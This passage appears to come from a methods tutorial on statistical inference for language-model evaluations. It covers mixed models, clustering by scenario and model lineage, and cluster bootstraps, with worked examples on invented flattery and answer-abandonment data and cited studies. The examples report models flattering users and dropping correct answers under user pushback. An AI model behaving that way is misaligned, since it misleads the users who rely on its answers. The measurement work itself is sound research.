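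The benchmark of Didenko and colleagues shows a similar pattern with larger differences. In its scenarios, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second of twenty models in all four roles on both value scales. The ranks of mid-ranked models varied much more between roles. On one scale, T-Lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another. Each role had its own 28 scenarios per scale, so some of that variation is due to which scenarios each role happened to have. A study that compared two mid-ranked models in a single role could still easily have ranked the wrong one higher.

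### Random intercepts and random slopes

Many researchers would analyse the 400 runs with a mixed model instead of averaging them first. A mixed model is a regression with fixed effects, such as the gap between A and B, and random effects, such as the effect of each scenario. It can use every run and handle missing data. Whether a random effect for scenario accounts for the clustering depends on which kind is included, though people often assume that it always does.

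The simplest version gives each scenario a random intercept:

$$y = \mu + \alpha x + u_s + e$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a run shows flattery and 0 if not, $x$ is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, and $e$ is the noise of a single run. The gap between the models is $\alpha$. The intercept $u_s$ raises or lowers both models equally in scenario $s$, so it cancels when the regression compares them. The equation assumes that the gap is the same in every scenario, so any variation in the gap from scenario to scenario (the interaction) ends up in $e$, which the regression treats as independent across the 400 runs.

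A random slope lets the gap vary:

$$y = \mu + (\alpha + v_s)\,x + u_s + e$$

Now $\alpha$ is the average gap and $v_s$ is how far the gap in scenario $s$ departs from that average. The term "random slope" comes from drawing a line from B's rate to A's rate in each scenario. A random intercept allows the lines to differ in height but keeps them parallel, while a random slope allows them to differ in steepness.

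These are the results of all the methods on the flattery data.

| Method | Lets the gap vary by scenario | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | no | 4.8 points | 3.3 | 0.0009 | 7 to 25 |
| Mixed model, random intercept only | no | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.0004 | 7 to 25 |
| Scenario rates, unpaired | yes | 11.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | −8 to 40 |
| Scenario rates, paired t-test | yes | 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.11 | −5 to 37 |
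| Mixed model, random intercept and slope | yes | 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.11 | −5 to 37 |

A random intercept alone makes the result look more significant than ignoring the scenarios would. It correctly removes the variation that A and B share, but it does not account for how the gap between them varies across scenarios. With a random slope as well, and equal numbers of runs, the mixed model gives the same answer as the paired t-test.

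Psycholinguists have argued about random slopes for more than a decade. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue that mixed models generalise best when they include every random effect that the design justifies, which they call the maximal structure. Their supporting simulations, described in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, used eight conditions that varied the number of test items, whether each item appeared under both treatments, and whether a true effect existed. Maximal models did well on both false positives and power, the chance of detecting a real difference.

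Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this protection can greatly reduce power. If the gap hardly varies, a slope adds uncertainty for no benefit, so they recommend keeping only the random effects that the data support. Large mixed models can also fail outright. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of random terms, and that a small dataset may not contain enough information to estimate them.

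The two sides would agree that the flattery data clearly support a slope, because the differences between scenarios vary four times as much as run noise alone would produce (p < 0.001). They could disagree if each scenario had only 5 runs, because a significance test would then usually miss an interaction of this size. A researcher who dropped the slope for that reason would report a standard error about a fifth too small. The case for leaving out slopes is stronger for secondary effects, such as those of prompt length, than for the effect the study is about. A study that makes a claim about a gap between two models across scenarios should therefore keep the slope for that gap.

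Experimenters can decide in advance what to drop if a statistical model won't converge. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for less central effects first. With two language models and a handful of scenarios, a paired t-test is an even simpler fallback, since it needs no fitting algorithm and so can't fail to converge.

Software can also remove a random effect without the researcher noticing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports that, in simulations with yes/no data and weak clustering, a standard program sometimes estimated the variance of the random effects as exactly zero. The model then becomes an ordinary regression that ignores clustering, so it is worth checking the estimated slope variance before trusting the standard error.

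### Extending the comparison to six models

Mandujano Reyes mainly considers how to compare more than two models. The data come from six small open models that answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Comparing every pair of models takes 15 tests, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On the real data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after.

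A mixed model with a random intercept for each subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding a random intercept for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests on the questions. Mandujano Reyes rightly concludes that the question intercept is essential because it captures the pairing. Without it, the fact that some questions are harder for every language model counts as noise.

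However, the fuller mixed model still has no term for the interaction between model and subject. The subject intercept is the same for all six models, so it cancels from every comparison between them, just like the scenario intercept in the flattery study. If one model is better at law and another at physics, that variation doesn't enter the standard error properly. (The interaction between model and *question* does. With one answer per question, it is part of the noise that the standard error is based on.)

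Mandujano Reyes presents the mixed model as a generalisation of Miller's formulas, including the paired and clustered one. Under the assumptions given, this holds for one model's average score, because a subject intercept makes scores within a subject correlated. It doesn't hold for the difference between two models. Miller's paired and clustered formula accounts for correlation between the differences within a cluster. In this mixed model those differences are uncorrelated, because the subject intercept is the only term that questions from the same subject share, and it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Adding a random effect for each combination of model and subject would allow the differences to be correlated, so the generalisation would hold for them too.

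It is unclear how much this would change the MMLU-Pro result, because none of the procedures compared includes a term for variation in the gap across subjects. Suppose the gap between two models varied from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error for a claim that extends to new subjects would then be about 0.0185 instead of 0.0128. A standard error of 0.0130 is fine for a claim about new questions from the same 14 subjects, which may be all a benchmark user wants.

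Researchers studying traits are more likely to be misled if they copy the recipe. In a study with eight scenarios and ten wordings of each, scenarios take the place of subjects and wordings of questions. Adding wordings would then reduce the standard error, even with the same eight scenarios, and that standard error would support only a claim about new wordings of those scenarios.

### Scenarios that share a hidden source

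All these methods assume that the researcher knows which rows belong together. A results file may list eight scenarios but contain fewer distinct ones, because some share a template or paraphrase one another.

Suppose scenarios 1 and 2 in the flattery study are the same story with a manager in one and a teacher in the other. The cautious approach is to average them into one unit. The seven remaining differences have a mean of 10.6 points and a standard error of 8.0, so t falls to 1.3 and p rises to 0.23. The estimated difference also falls, because the story that elicited flattery from model A no longer counts twice.

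Ten paraphrases of a question are best treated as wordings of one scenario, even though they look like ten scenarios in a results file. Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as having the more interesting culture. Changing the context of the choice, for instance from a news article to a Reddit post, produced a significant shift in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30. At least for this model and task, paraphrases therefore add much less variation than new situations would.

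Comparing embeddings can reveal some similarities between prompts that are hard to spot by eye. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, compared the embeddings of prompts from well-known benchmarks and found them more tightly clustered than a random scatter in all fifteen sets. For four sets of adversarial prompts, which try to make a model misbehave, they grouped similar prompts and estimated that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

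Their method also changes the estimates, because it gives each group equal weight however many prompts the group contains. For Mamba-2.8B and one type of attack, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%. The 95% interval ran from 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40% from the ordinary formula. The new interval is narrower, even though the method finds fewer independent samples, because the method assumes one success rate for all the prompts in a group and then averages over the groups in the benchmark. This treats the groups as fixed, so the interval doesn't allow for kinds of attack that the benchmark leaves out. For a claim about scenarios in general, a researcher could use embeddings to find the groups but should then run a paired t-test on the group averages.

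Embeddings capture how similar two prompts are as text, which can differ from how similarly a model behaves on them. Two prompts about an office dispute may have close embeddings yet provoke opposite responses if only one mentions that nobody will check the work. A prompt about cooking may also be far from one about banking even though both give the model the same easy way to avoid lying. It is safer to use embeddings to flag scenarios for a closer look, and to record where each scenario came from while writing it.

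Recording which scenarios are related is especially important when a language model writes them. Didenko and colleagues generated theirs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three experts approved 91 scenarios from a first batch, and the model used these as examples when writing the rest. The researchers found only one pair that shared more than half its words, an accidental duplicate. But a scenario can repeat an example's conflict in different words. If each of the 91 examples led to a family of related scenarios, the number of independent units could be closer to 91 than to the 224 distinct scenarios in the benchmark. If the families were recorded, anyone could check this by clustering on them.

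Even with clustering on families, all the scenarios still come from a single generator, which raises the same problem as a single human author. In both cases, the remedy is to check the gap between A and B on scenarios from another source.

Two models with different names can also be duplicates. In the same benchmark, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical results on all 214 scenarios that both answered, so the researchers concluded that their panel of twenty named models effectively contained nineteen.

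## Testing a difference between groups of models when lineages are few

Some developers finish training with a stage that rewards answers users rated highly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models trained this way are more likely to drop a correct answer when the user disputes it. The researcher tests six lineages, three with the stage and three without. Each lineage has four models, and each model is run 200 times, for 800 runs per lineage and 4,800 in total. The results below are invented.

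| Lineage | Rating stage | Lineage average | Its four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 52% | 49, 51, 53, 55 |
| B | yes | 44% | 41, 43, 45, 47 |
| C | yes | 36% | 33, 35, 37, 39 |
| D | no | 38% | 35, 37, 39, 41 |
| E | no | 30% | 27, 29, 31, 33 |
| F | no | 22% | 19, 21, 23, 25 |

The lineages with the rating stage average 44% and the others 30%, a gap of 14 points.

### Runs, models or lineages

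If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.63 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2400} + \tfrac{1}{2400}\right)} \approx 0.014,$$

and the gap would be 10 standard errors. A t-test on the 24 model averages is less extreme. Models in the same group have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so the standard error is $7.2\sqrt{2/12} \approx 2.9$ points, t = 4.8 and p is about 0.0001.

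A t-test on the six lineage averages gives a different result. Their standard deviation within each group is 8 points, so the standard error of the gap is $8\sqrt{2/3} \approx 6.5$ points, which gives t = 2.1 and p = 0.10. With only six averages, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −4 to 32 points.

The test on lineages is the right one for a claim about the rating stage. Lineage A's models share that stage, but they also share their pretraining data, the people who rated their answers and the developer's idea of a good answer. Any of these could be the reason they back down so often. A fifth model from lineage A would have inherited all of them, so testing it wouldn't separate the rating stage from the rest. The researcher needs models from another developer that also used a rating stage but made the other choices independently. The data already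 show how much those choices can matter, since lineage D has no rating stage, yet its models back down slightly more often than those of lineage C.

With $L$ lineages in each group and $k$ models in each lineage, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{L}\left(\sigma_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{k}\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the true lineage averages within a group, and $\sigma_M$ is that of the observed model averages within a lineage. In squared points, $\sigma_L^2$ is about 62 and $\sigma_M^2$ is about 7. Models within a lineage differ by no more than the sampling noise expected from 200 runs. Testing unlimited models from the same six lineages would lower the standard error only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But doubling the number of models in each lineage would raise t in the test by models from 4.8 to 6.9, if the new models were distributed like the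 existing ones.

A mixed model with a random intercept for lineage gives the same standard error as the test on lineage averages. The lineage intercept doesn't cancel as the scenario intercept did in the flattery study, because each lineage is in only one group. The p-value must still allow for the small number of lineages, because comparing the test statistic of 2.1 with a normal distribution would give p = 0.03, which is too small.

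Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1889, Francis Galton objected that societies with the same custom may have inherited it from a common ancestor or borrowed it from one another, so they aren't separate tests of why the custom arises. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, raised the same objection about related species. Because biologists often have a family tree to work from, he could also suggest comparing neighbouring branches of the tree as a remedy.

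### How much related models resemble each other

In the invented data, the averages of models from the same lineage have an intraclass correlation of 0.90, so the 12 models in each group give about as much information as three independent ones. Real lineages may be less uniform, but even with a correlation of 0.2 and four models per lineage, the design effect is 1.6, and a standard error that treats the models as independent is about a fifth too small.

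In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the models' deviations from human ratings.

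When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face leaderboard question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much a shared origin adds to agreement, holding accuracy constant. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added another 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added 2.2 points. For the résumés, a shared developer added 0.021 to the correlation, which was not significantly different from zero.

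These amounts are small next to the agreement among models in general. But a tendency that all models share shifts both groups equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the extra resemblance within lineages is what matters for the test. The coefficients describe mistakes on questions with right answers, so it is uncertain how far they apply to traits. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, with each model in 348 of them, and the very small standard errors, 0.003 for developer and 0.001 for architecture, are reliable only if the regression allowed for that overlap.

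Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure of genetic similarity to language models. They gave each model the openings of lines from mathematical texts or computer code and sampled its next few characters many times. Two models are similar if they tend to continue the same openings in the same way:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

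Here $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's samples that continue opening $g$ with $a$. The measure is 1 if the two models have identical shares and 0 if they never give the same continuation. Tests suggested that 128 openings with 32 samples each were a good compromise between precision and the amount of sampling.

Yax and colleagues used these similarities to build family trees covering 111 open and 45 closed models. For five Mistral models whose ancestry was known, the reconstructed tree branched in the same way as the real one. They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores, and tested the predictions by leaving out one whole family at a time. Scores can be highly correlated within a family, so leaving out one model at a time would have let the prediction rely on other models in the same family.

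The evidence closest to a behavioural trait comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and looked at which models shared the same unusual answers. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their closest match. About 43 would be expected if models differed only in how often they gave unusual answers and how unusual those answers were. Models therefore resembled their relatives more than this baseline predicts, but many were closest to an unrelated model.

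Some closely related models differed a great deal. Parikh scored each model in bits by how improbable its answers were given those of all the other models. Each additional bit means that the answers were half as likely on average. DeepSeek v3-0324 scored 1.61 and its descendant v3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score in the study, although both derive from the same base model. Later training evidently influenced this trait far more than the shared base did.

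Researchers therefore have to judge how closely sibling models resemble each other on the trait in question. A study with three lineages in each group gives only a rough estimate of this, so the lineage is the safer default unit. A low estimated correlation between siblings isn't enough reason to count models instead.

### Where one lineage ends and another begins

Grouping models by developer, base model or training pipeline usually gives the same lineages, but not always. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Tülu therefore belongs with the Llama models when the claim is about pretraining data, but with the institute's own OLMo models, which went through similar post-training, when the claim is about post-training. A useful rule is to put models in one lineage if a single decision explains why they all have, or all lack, the feature in question.

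Models can also acquire traits from other lineages through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, or merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models into one. If lineage B's developer had trained its models on the outputs of lineage A, B's models might have picked up A's habit of backing down, whatever the effect of B's own rating stage. The researcher could then count A and B as one lineage, keep them separate or leave B out. No choice is right in every case, so it is best to report the result for each plausible one.

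Developers don't always disclose such links. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, but knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Such close agreement is a good reason to count them as one unit, whatever its cause.

Clustering models by their outputs can reveal possible links, but it doesn't settle how many lineages there are. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, grouped 37 models by their shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. Some groups matched developers, with Anthropic's models in one and most Llama models in two neighbouring ones. But Llama 3 70B Instruct was unlike every other model, including the base model it came from. Another clustering method gave less distinct groups, and Bradley recommends reading such results qualitatively.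 It is better not to group models by the trait being tested, because that would merge lineages simply for having similar scores.

The invented data show how much the number of units can matter. If lineages A and B are linked, the researcher averages them into one unit at 48%. Suppose instead that all six lineages are separate, but each contains two generations with different base models, and the newer generation has the two higher scores. Someone could then argue for twelve units.

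| Unit | Number with and without the stage | Gap | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2,400 and 2,400 | 14 points | 1.4 points | below 0.0001 | 11 to 17 |
| Model | 12 and 12 | 14 | 2.9 | 0.0001 | 8 to 20 |
| Generation | 6 and 6 | 14 | 4.3 | 0.009 | 4 to 24 |
| Lineage | 3 and 3 | 14 | 6.5 | 0.10 | −4 to 32 |
| Lineage, with A and B as one | 2 and 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 0.21 | −12 to 36 |

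Counting generations as separate units is hard to defend here. Two generations from one developer are only 4 points apart, while developers in the same group are 8 or 16 points apart, so the generations aren't independent. The case for counting them would be stronger if generations differed as much as developers do and if each developer had decided afresh for each generation whether to use the rating stage. A researcher who defines the lineages before seeing the results can't choose, even unintentionally, the definition that gives the lowest p-value.

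### Random intercepts for models

Some published studies leave the variation between models out of their tests. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gave 18 models 230 scenarios in which a user asks for advice or support. It measured goal displacement, in which a model offers reassurance instead of the practical help the user wanted. On the 130 scenarios designed to provoke it, the rate was 2.6% for seven frontier models, 8.8% for four mid-tier models, 10.8% for four large open-weight models and 23.6% for three small ones.

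They tested the difference between these tiers with a mixed model that had a random intercept for scenario but none for model, and obtained $p < 10^{-32}$. They left out a model intercept because each tier contains only three to seven models. They argue that it would be partly confounded with tier and make the test too conservative.

Each model belongs to only one tier, so tier and a model intercept compete to explain the same variation. A test of whether tier predicts displacement in other models still needs the model intercept, because it captures how much models within a tier differ. A difference between tiers is convincing only if it is large relative to that variation. Eighteen models in four tiers are enough to estimate the variation within tiers, though not precisely. The scenario intercept can't replace the model intercept, because every tier faced the same scenarios.

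Analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to more than two groups, gives p ≈ 0.06 when applied to the published rates with each model counted once. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses only the ranks of those rates, gives p ≈ 0.05. The tiers may well differ, but the evidence is much weaker than the original p-value of $10^{-32}$ suggests. The original test is still reasonable for a claim about these 18 models alone.

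Much of the variation within tiers comes from two related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had a rate of 17.0%, while no other frontier model exceeded 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 32.3%, while no other mid-tier model exceeded 2.3%. Leaving both out would lower the analysis-of-variance p-value to below 0.001, but it would be wrong to choose that analysis after seeing the data. So how clear the tier difference looks depends heavily on one generation of models from one developer.

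A random intercept for model doesn't always help. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) studied whether models can tell words they produced from words the user supplied. They tested six models from two families (four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llama models). Their main analyses treat model as fixed. As a check, they repeated several analyses with a random intercept for model, and all the main results held.

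That check is weaker than it seems because every model took part in every condition, so each model's intercept cancels when conditions are compared, as the scenario intercept did in the flattery study. A claim about other models would need a random slope for condition. For example, splitting the task over several turns made models less likely to miscopy the supplied word (z = −10.9 in the random-intercept analysis). But the error rate fell in only five of the six models, and six coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues say that their estimates of differences between models apply only to these six, which fits their main analyses.

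### When only one lineage has the feature

Ranjan and colleagues also suggest that the number of parameters a model uses at a time matters more for this ability than its total number. They base this on Llama 4, the largest model in the study, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text and performed no better than smaller models on several measures. Llama 4 was the only model in the study with that design, so anything else peculiar to it could explain the result equally well. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the idea needs testing on more models of this type.

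Explanations based on developers' training methods often have the same weakness. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and presented the users as coming from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey data from each country. On average, the advice scored as more individualist than the survey data by 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

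Jeripity Venkata suggests that broader multilingual training probably lowered Gemini's score. The paper also links Claude's higher score to Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, which it describes as encoding individual autonomy. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has only one model from each developer, so it can't show how much scores vary among developers who use the same method, and adding more answers, dilemmas or countries wouldn't change that.

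The results give little support to the explanation for Claude, because GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher and the paper doesn't attribute any such principles to it. Gemini's lower score might also be due to the size or type of model, since Ariel and Laban class Gemini 2.5 Flash as mid-tier and GPT-5.4 as frontier. With three models and this many possible explanations, it is best to report the difference as a fact about these three models and leave the causes as ideas for another study.

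### Features that change within a lineage

A training feature can also vary within a lineage. If a developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model made during training, researchers can compare the trait before and after a particular stage, so that each lineage provides its own comparison.

Suppose the models in lineages A, B and C backed down in 41%, 28% and 21% of runs just before the rating stage. Their rates afterwards were 52%, 44% and 36%, so the increases are 11, 16 and 15 points. The average increase is 14 points, the same as the gap between the two groups of lineages. But the increases have a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so the standard error is 1.5, t = 9.2 and p = 0.01. The 95% interval runs from 7 to 21 points.

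These three lineages give clearer evidence than all six did in the earlier comparison, because the large differences between developers cancel, leaving only the variation in the stage's effect from lineage to lineage. The lineage is still the unit of analysis, so the test uses three increases, not twelve. The comparison can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of anything else that changed during the stage, including the extra training itself. To do that, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model for just as long without the ratings.

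Ariel and Laban made several comparisons of this kind. In OLMo-2 7B, goal displacement was 30.8% in the base model and almost the same after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It fell to 7.7% after preference optimisation, a later stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Displacement also fell from 26.9% to 6.9% between the base and final versions of a Qwen 2.5 model, and from 14.6% to 6.9% between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

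Each of these falls was statistically significant across scenarios, the weakest with p = 0.013. A t-test on the three falls, with the lineage as the unit, gives p = 0.07, because Mistral's fall was much smaller than the other two. The three comparisons also cover different changes in training, and only OLMo-2 had checkpoints that could separate the two stages, so Ariel and Laban don't claim to have found the cause of lower displacement in other developers' models.

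Parikh found a different pattern for one-word answers. Supervised fine-tuning moved models towards the most common answers by 3.4, 2.1 and 3.1 bits in three training pipelines, while later stages changed little. Part of that shift occurred because the base models had difficulty answering a question at all. All three pipelines, two for OLMo 3 models and one for Tülu 3, came from the Allen Institute for AI, so they are closer to one unit than to three for a claim about supervised fine-tuning in general.

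Parikh also tested whether newer models give more conventional answers than older ones. Release order varies within each lineage, so Parikh could subtract each lineage's average score to remove the differences between lineages. Across 58 models in six lineages, the correlation between release order and the remaining score was −0.27, so newer models tended to be more conventional. To see how often chance would produce so strong a correlation, Parikh shuffled the release order within each lineage 20,000 times, which gave p = 0.042.

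This p-value is probably too low. The shuffling assumes that, without a trend, every order of the scores is equally likely, but successive releases often resemble each other. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored between 1.00 and 1.21 bits, for example, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 2.29. A score that drifts slowly from release to release can easily look like a trend. The test also applies only to these six lineages. Parikh reports a decline in four of them, but if each lineage were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

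Parikh was careful not to rely on the significant result, because release order was confounded with model size. When only models of a similar class within each lineage were compared, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42). Leaving out Claude, whose most recent generation had become less conventional, changed it to −0.40 (p = 0.014). Parikh noted that this exclusion was chosen after seeing the data, and described the result as four lineages becoming more conventional and Claude reversing, "not as a panel-wide law".

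## Resampling scenarios, lineages or both

The standard errors for the flattery and rating-stage studies came from formulas, but a bootstrap estimates them by simulation. The researcher treats the observed data as a stand-in for the wider set the data came from. They draw thousands of new datasets from the observed data with replacement, so a new dataset can contain one item twice and leave another out, and they recalculate the result for each. The standard deviation of these results is the bootstrap standard error, and the range holding the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

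Resampling is useful for results whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as ratios and fitted curves. But the researcher still has to choose whether to resample scenarios, lineages or both, and that choice sets the unit of analysis. The interval reflects only variation in what was resampled.

### Drawing runs

The ordinary bootstrap treats every run as independent. For the flattery study, the steps are:

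1. Draw 200 runs with replacement from model A's runs, and 200 from model B's.
2. Calculate A's flattery rate minus B's.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The standard error is 4.8 points and the interval runs from about 7 to 25, the same as the formula for independent runs gives. This interval applies to the narrowest claim, that A flattered more than B in these eight scenarios. For that claim, it is slightly better to resample 25 runs separately for each model in each scenario, so that every new dataset keeps the original mix of scenarios. The standard error is then 4.3 points.

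### Drawing whole scenarios

For a claim about scenarios of this kind, the researcher draws scenarios instead. This is a cluster bootstrap:

1. Put all the runs of a scenario, from both models, into one block.
2. Draw eight blocks with replacement from the eight.
3. Calculate A's rate minus B's over the drawn blocks, counting a block twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

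One draw might contain scenarios 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, which gives a gap of 10.5 points instead of 16. About one draw in ten contains neither scenario 1 nor scenario 2, which account for most of the original gap. The average gap in those draws is only about 3 points.

The standard error is 8.3 points, and the 95% percentile interval runs from about 1 to 33, just excluding zero. With only eight scenarios, a percentile interval is too narrow, so the t-test's interval of −5 to 37 is safer to report.

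Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, used this method with more scenarios. They tested whether five models would protect a user from rental scams. They wrote 20 scenario families, each built around one fictional property. Each family had 15 conversations, covering a legitimate version and four kinds of scam, each in three styles of wording. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 20 families with replacement and kept all 15 conversations of a drawn family together. When they compared two models, they used the same drawn families for both.

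GPT-4o intervened in 55% of the 240 scam conversations. The usual formula for independent observations would give an interval from 49% to 62%, while the family bootstrap gave 45% to 67%. The two methods differed more for false alarms. GPT-4o intervened in 20% of the 60 legitimate conversations, with a bootstrap interval from 5% to 40%. Twenty independent conversations would give the same interval, so GPT-4o probably responded almost identically to the three wordings of each legitimate conversation.

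Resampling clusters doesn't always widen an interval. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 50% of the scam conversations, and its interval of 45% to 55% is slightly narrower than the one the usual formula would give. Every family contains the same mix of scams, so a model that reacts mainly to the type of scam will have a similar rate in every family. The usual formula gives a wider interval because it counts the differences between types as noise.

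The study also shows a limit of all bootstraps, which is that they can only resample the observed data. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened, so every resampled dataset had a rate of 0% and the interval ran from 0% to 0%, even though a twenty-first family might have provoked an intervention.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters. The library's paired comparison of two models uses one difference per item, so a researcher with several prompts per scenario should first average the differences within each scenario.

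### Drawing lineages, then models

A nested bootstrap follows a hierarchy from the top down. For the rating-stage study, the steps are:

1. Draw three lineages with replacement from the three with the rating stage, and three from those without it.
2. For each drawn lineage, draw four models with replacement from its four, keeping all of a model's runs together. If a lineage came up twice, draw its models afresh each time.
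3. Average the models within each lineage and the lineages within each group, then subtract one group's average from the other's.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

This resampling tests the claim that, in the scenarios studied, lineages with the rating stage back down more often than lineages without it. A researcher who wants to generalise only to other models from these six lineages would skip step 1 and draw models within each lineage.

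The bootstrap standard error is 5.4 points, and the interval runs from about 3 to 25. The t-test on the same lineages gave a standard error of 6.5 points and an interval of −4 to 32. Relying on the bootstrap here is unwise because a group of three lineages has only 27 possible ordered draws, and one in nine of them repeats a single lineage three times.

Step 2 makes little difference. Without it, the standard error would be 5.3 points. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, say that when one factor is nested in another, it is common practice to resample only the outer factor. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, compared six ways of resampling data that come in blocks and, for an overall average, preferred resampling only whole blocks to also resampling the observations within them.

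In the flattery data, the eight scenario differences vary partly because each rate comes from only 25 runs, so resampling scenarios already captures the run noise. Resampling runs within each scenario as well counts that noise twice and raises the standard error from 8.3 to 9.4 points, compared with 8.9 from the t-test. The bootstrap underestimates the standard error when there are few scenarios, and here the extra noise happens to offset that. The size of the offset depends on the number of runs, so it isn't a reason to prefer resampling both.

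METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, uses a three-level nested bootstrap. The bootstrap draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. The estimate comes from a fitted curve, so a bootstrap is a convenient way to get an interval. Because the model stays fixed, the interval covers that model's performance on other task families of the same sort.

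### When both scenarios and lineages vary

Lineages and scenarios are crossed in the rating-stage study, so a nested bootstrap can't represent both. Assumed numbers illustrate how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the 14-point gap.

Suppose each model's 200 runs are spread evenly over eight scenarios. The true averages of lineages in the same group have a variance of 51.5 squared points (a standard deviation of about 7 points). The gap between the groups has a variance of 350 across scenarios (a standard deviation of about 19). Each lineage also departs from its group's pattern in each scenario, and this lineage-by-scenario term has a variance of 100, including the run noise.

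If the claim covers new lineages but only these eight scenarios, the unit is a lineage's average over the scenarios. Averaging over eight scenarios divides the lineage-by-scenario variance by 8, and each group has three lineages:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\left(51.5 + \tfrac{100}{8}\right)} \approx 6.5$$

This is the standard error from the t-test on lineages. If the claim covers new scenarios but only these six lineages, the unit is the gap between the groups in one scenario. Each gap compares two averages of three lineages, and there are eight gaps:

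$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\left(350 + \tfrac{2 \times 100}{3}\right)} \approx 7.2$$

If the claim covers new lineages and new scenarios, all three sources contribute, each divided by the number of times the study sampled it:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2 \times 51.5}{3} + \tfrac{350}{8} + \tfrac{2 \times 100}{3 \times 8}} = \sqrt{34.3 + 43.8 + 8.3} \approx 9.3$$

The gap is then only 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.1 if we cluster on lineages alone and 1.9 if we cluster on scenarios alone.

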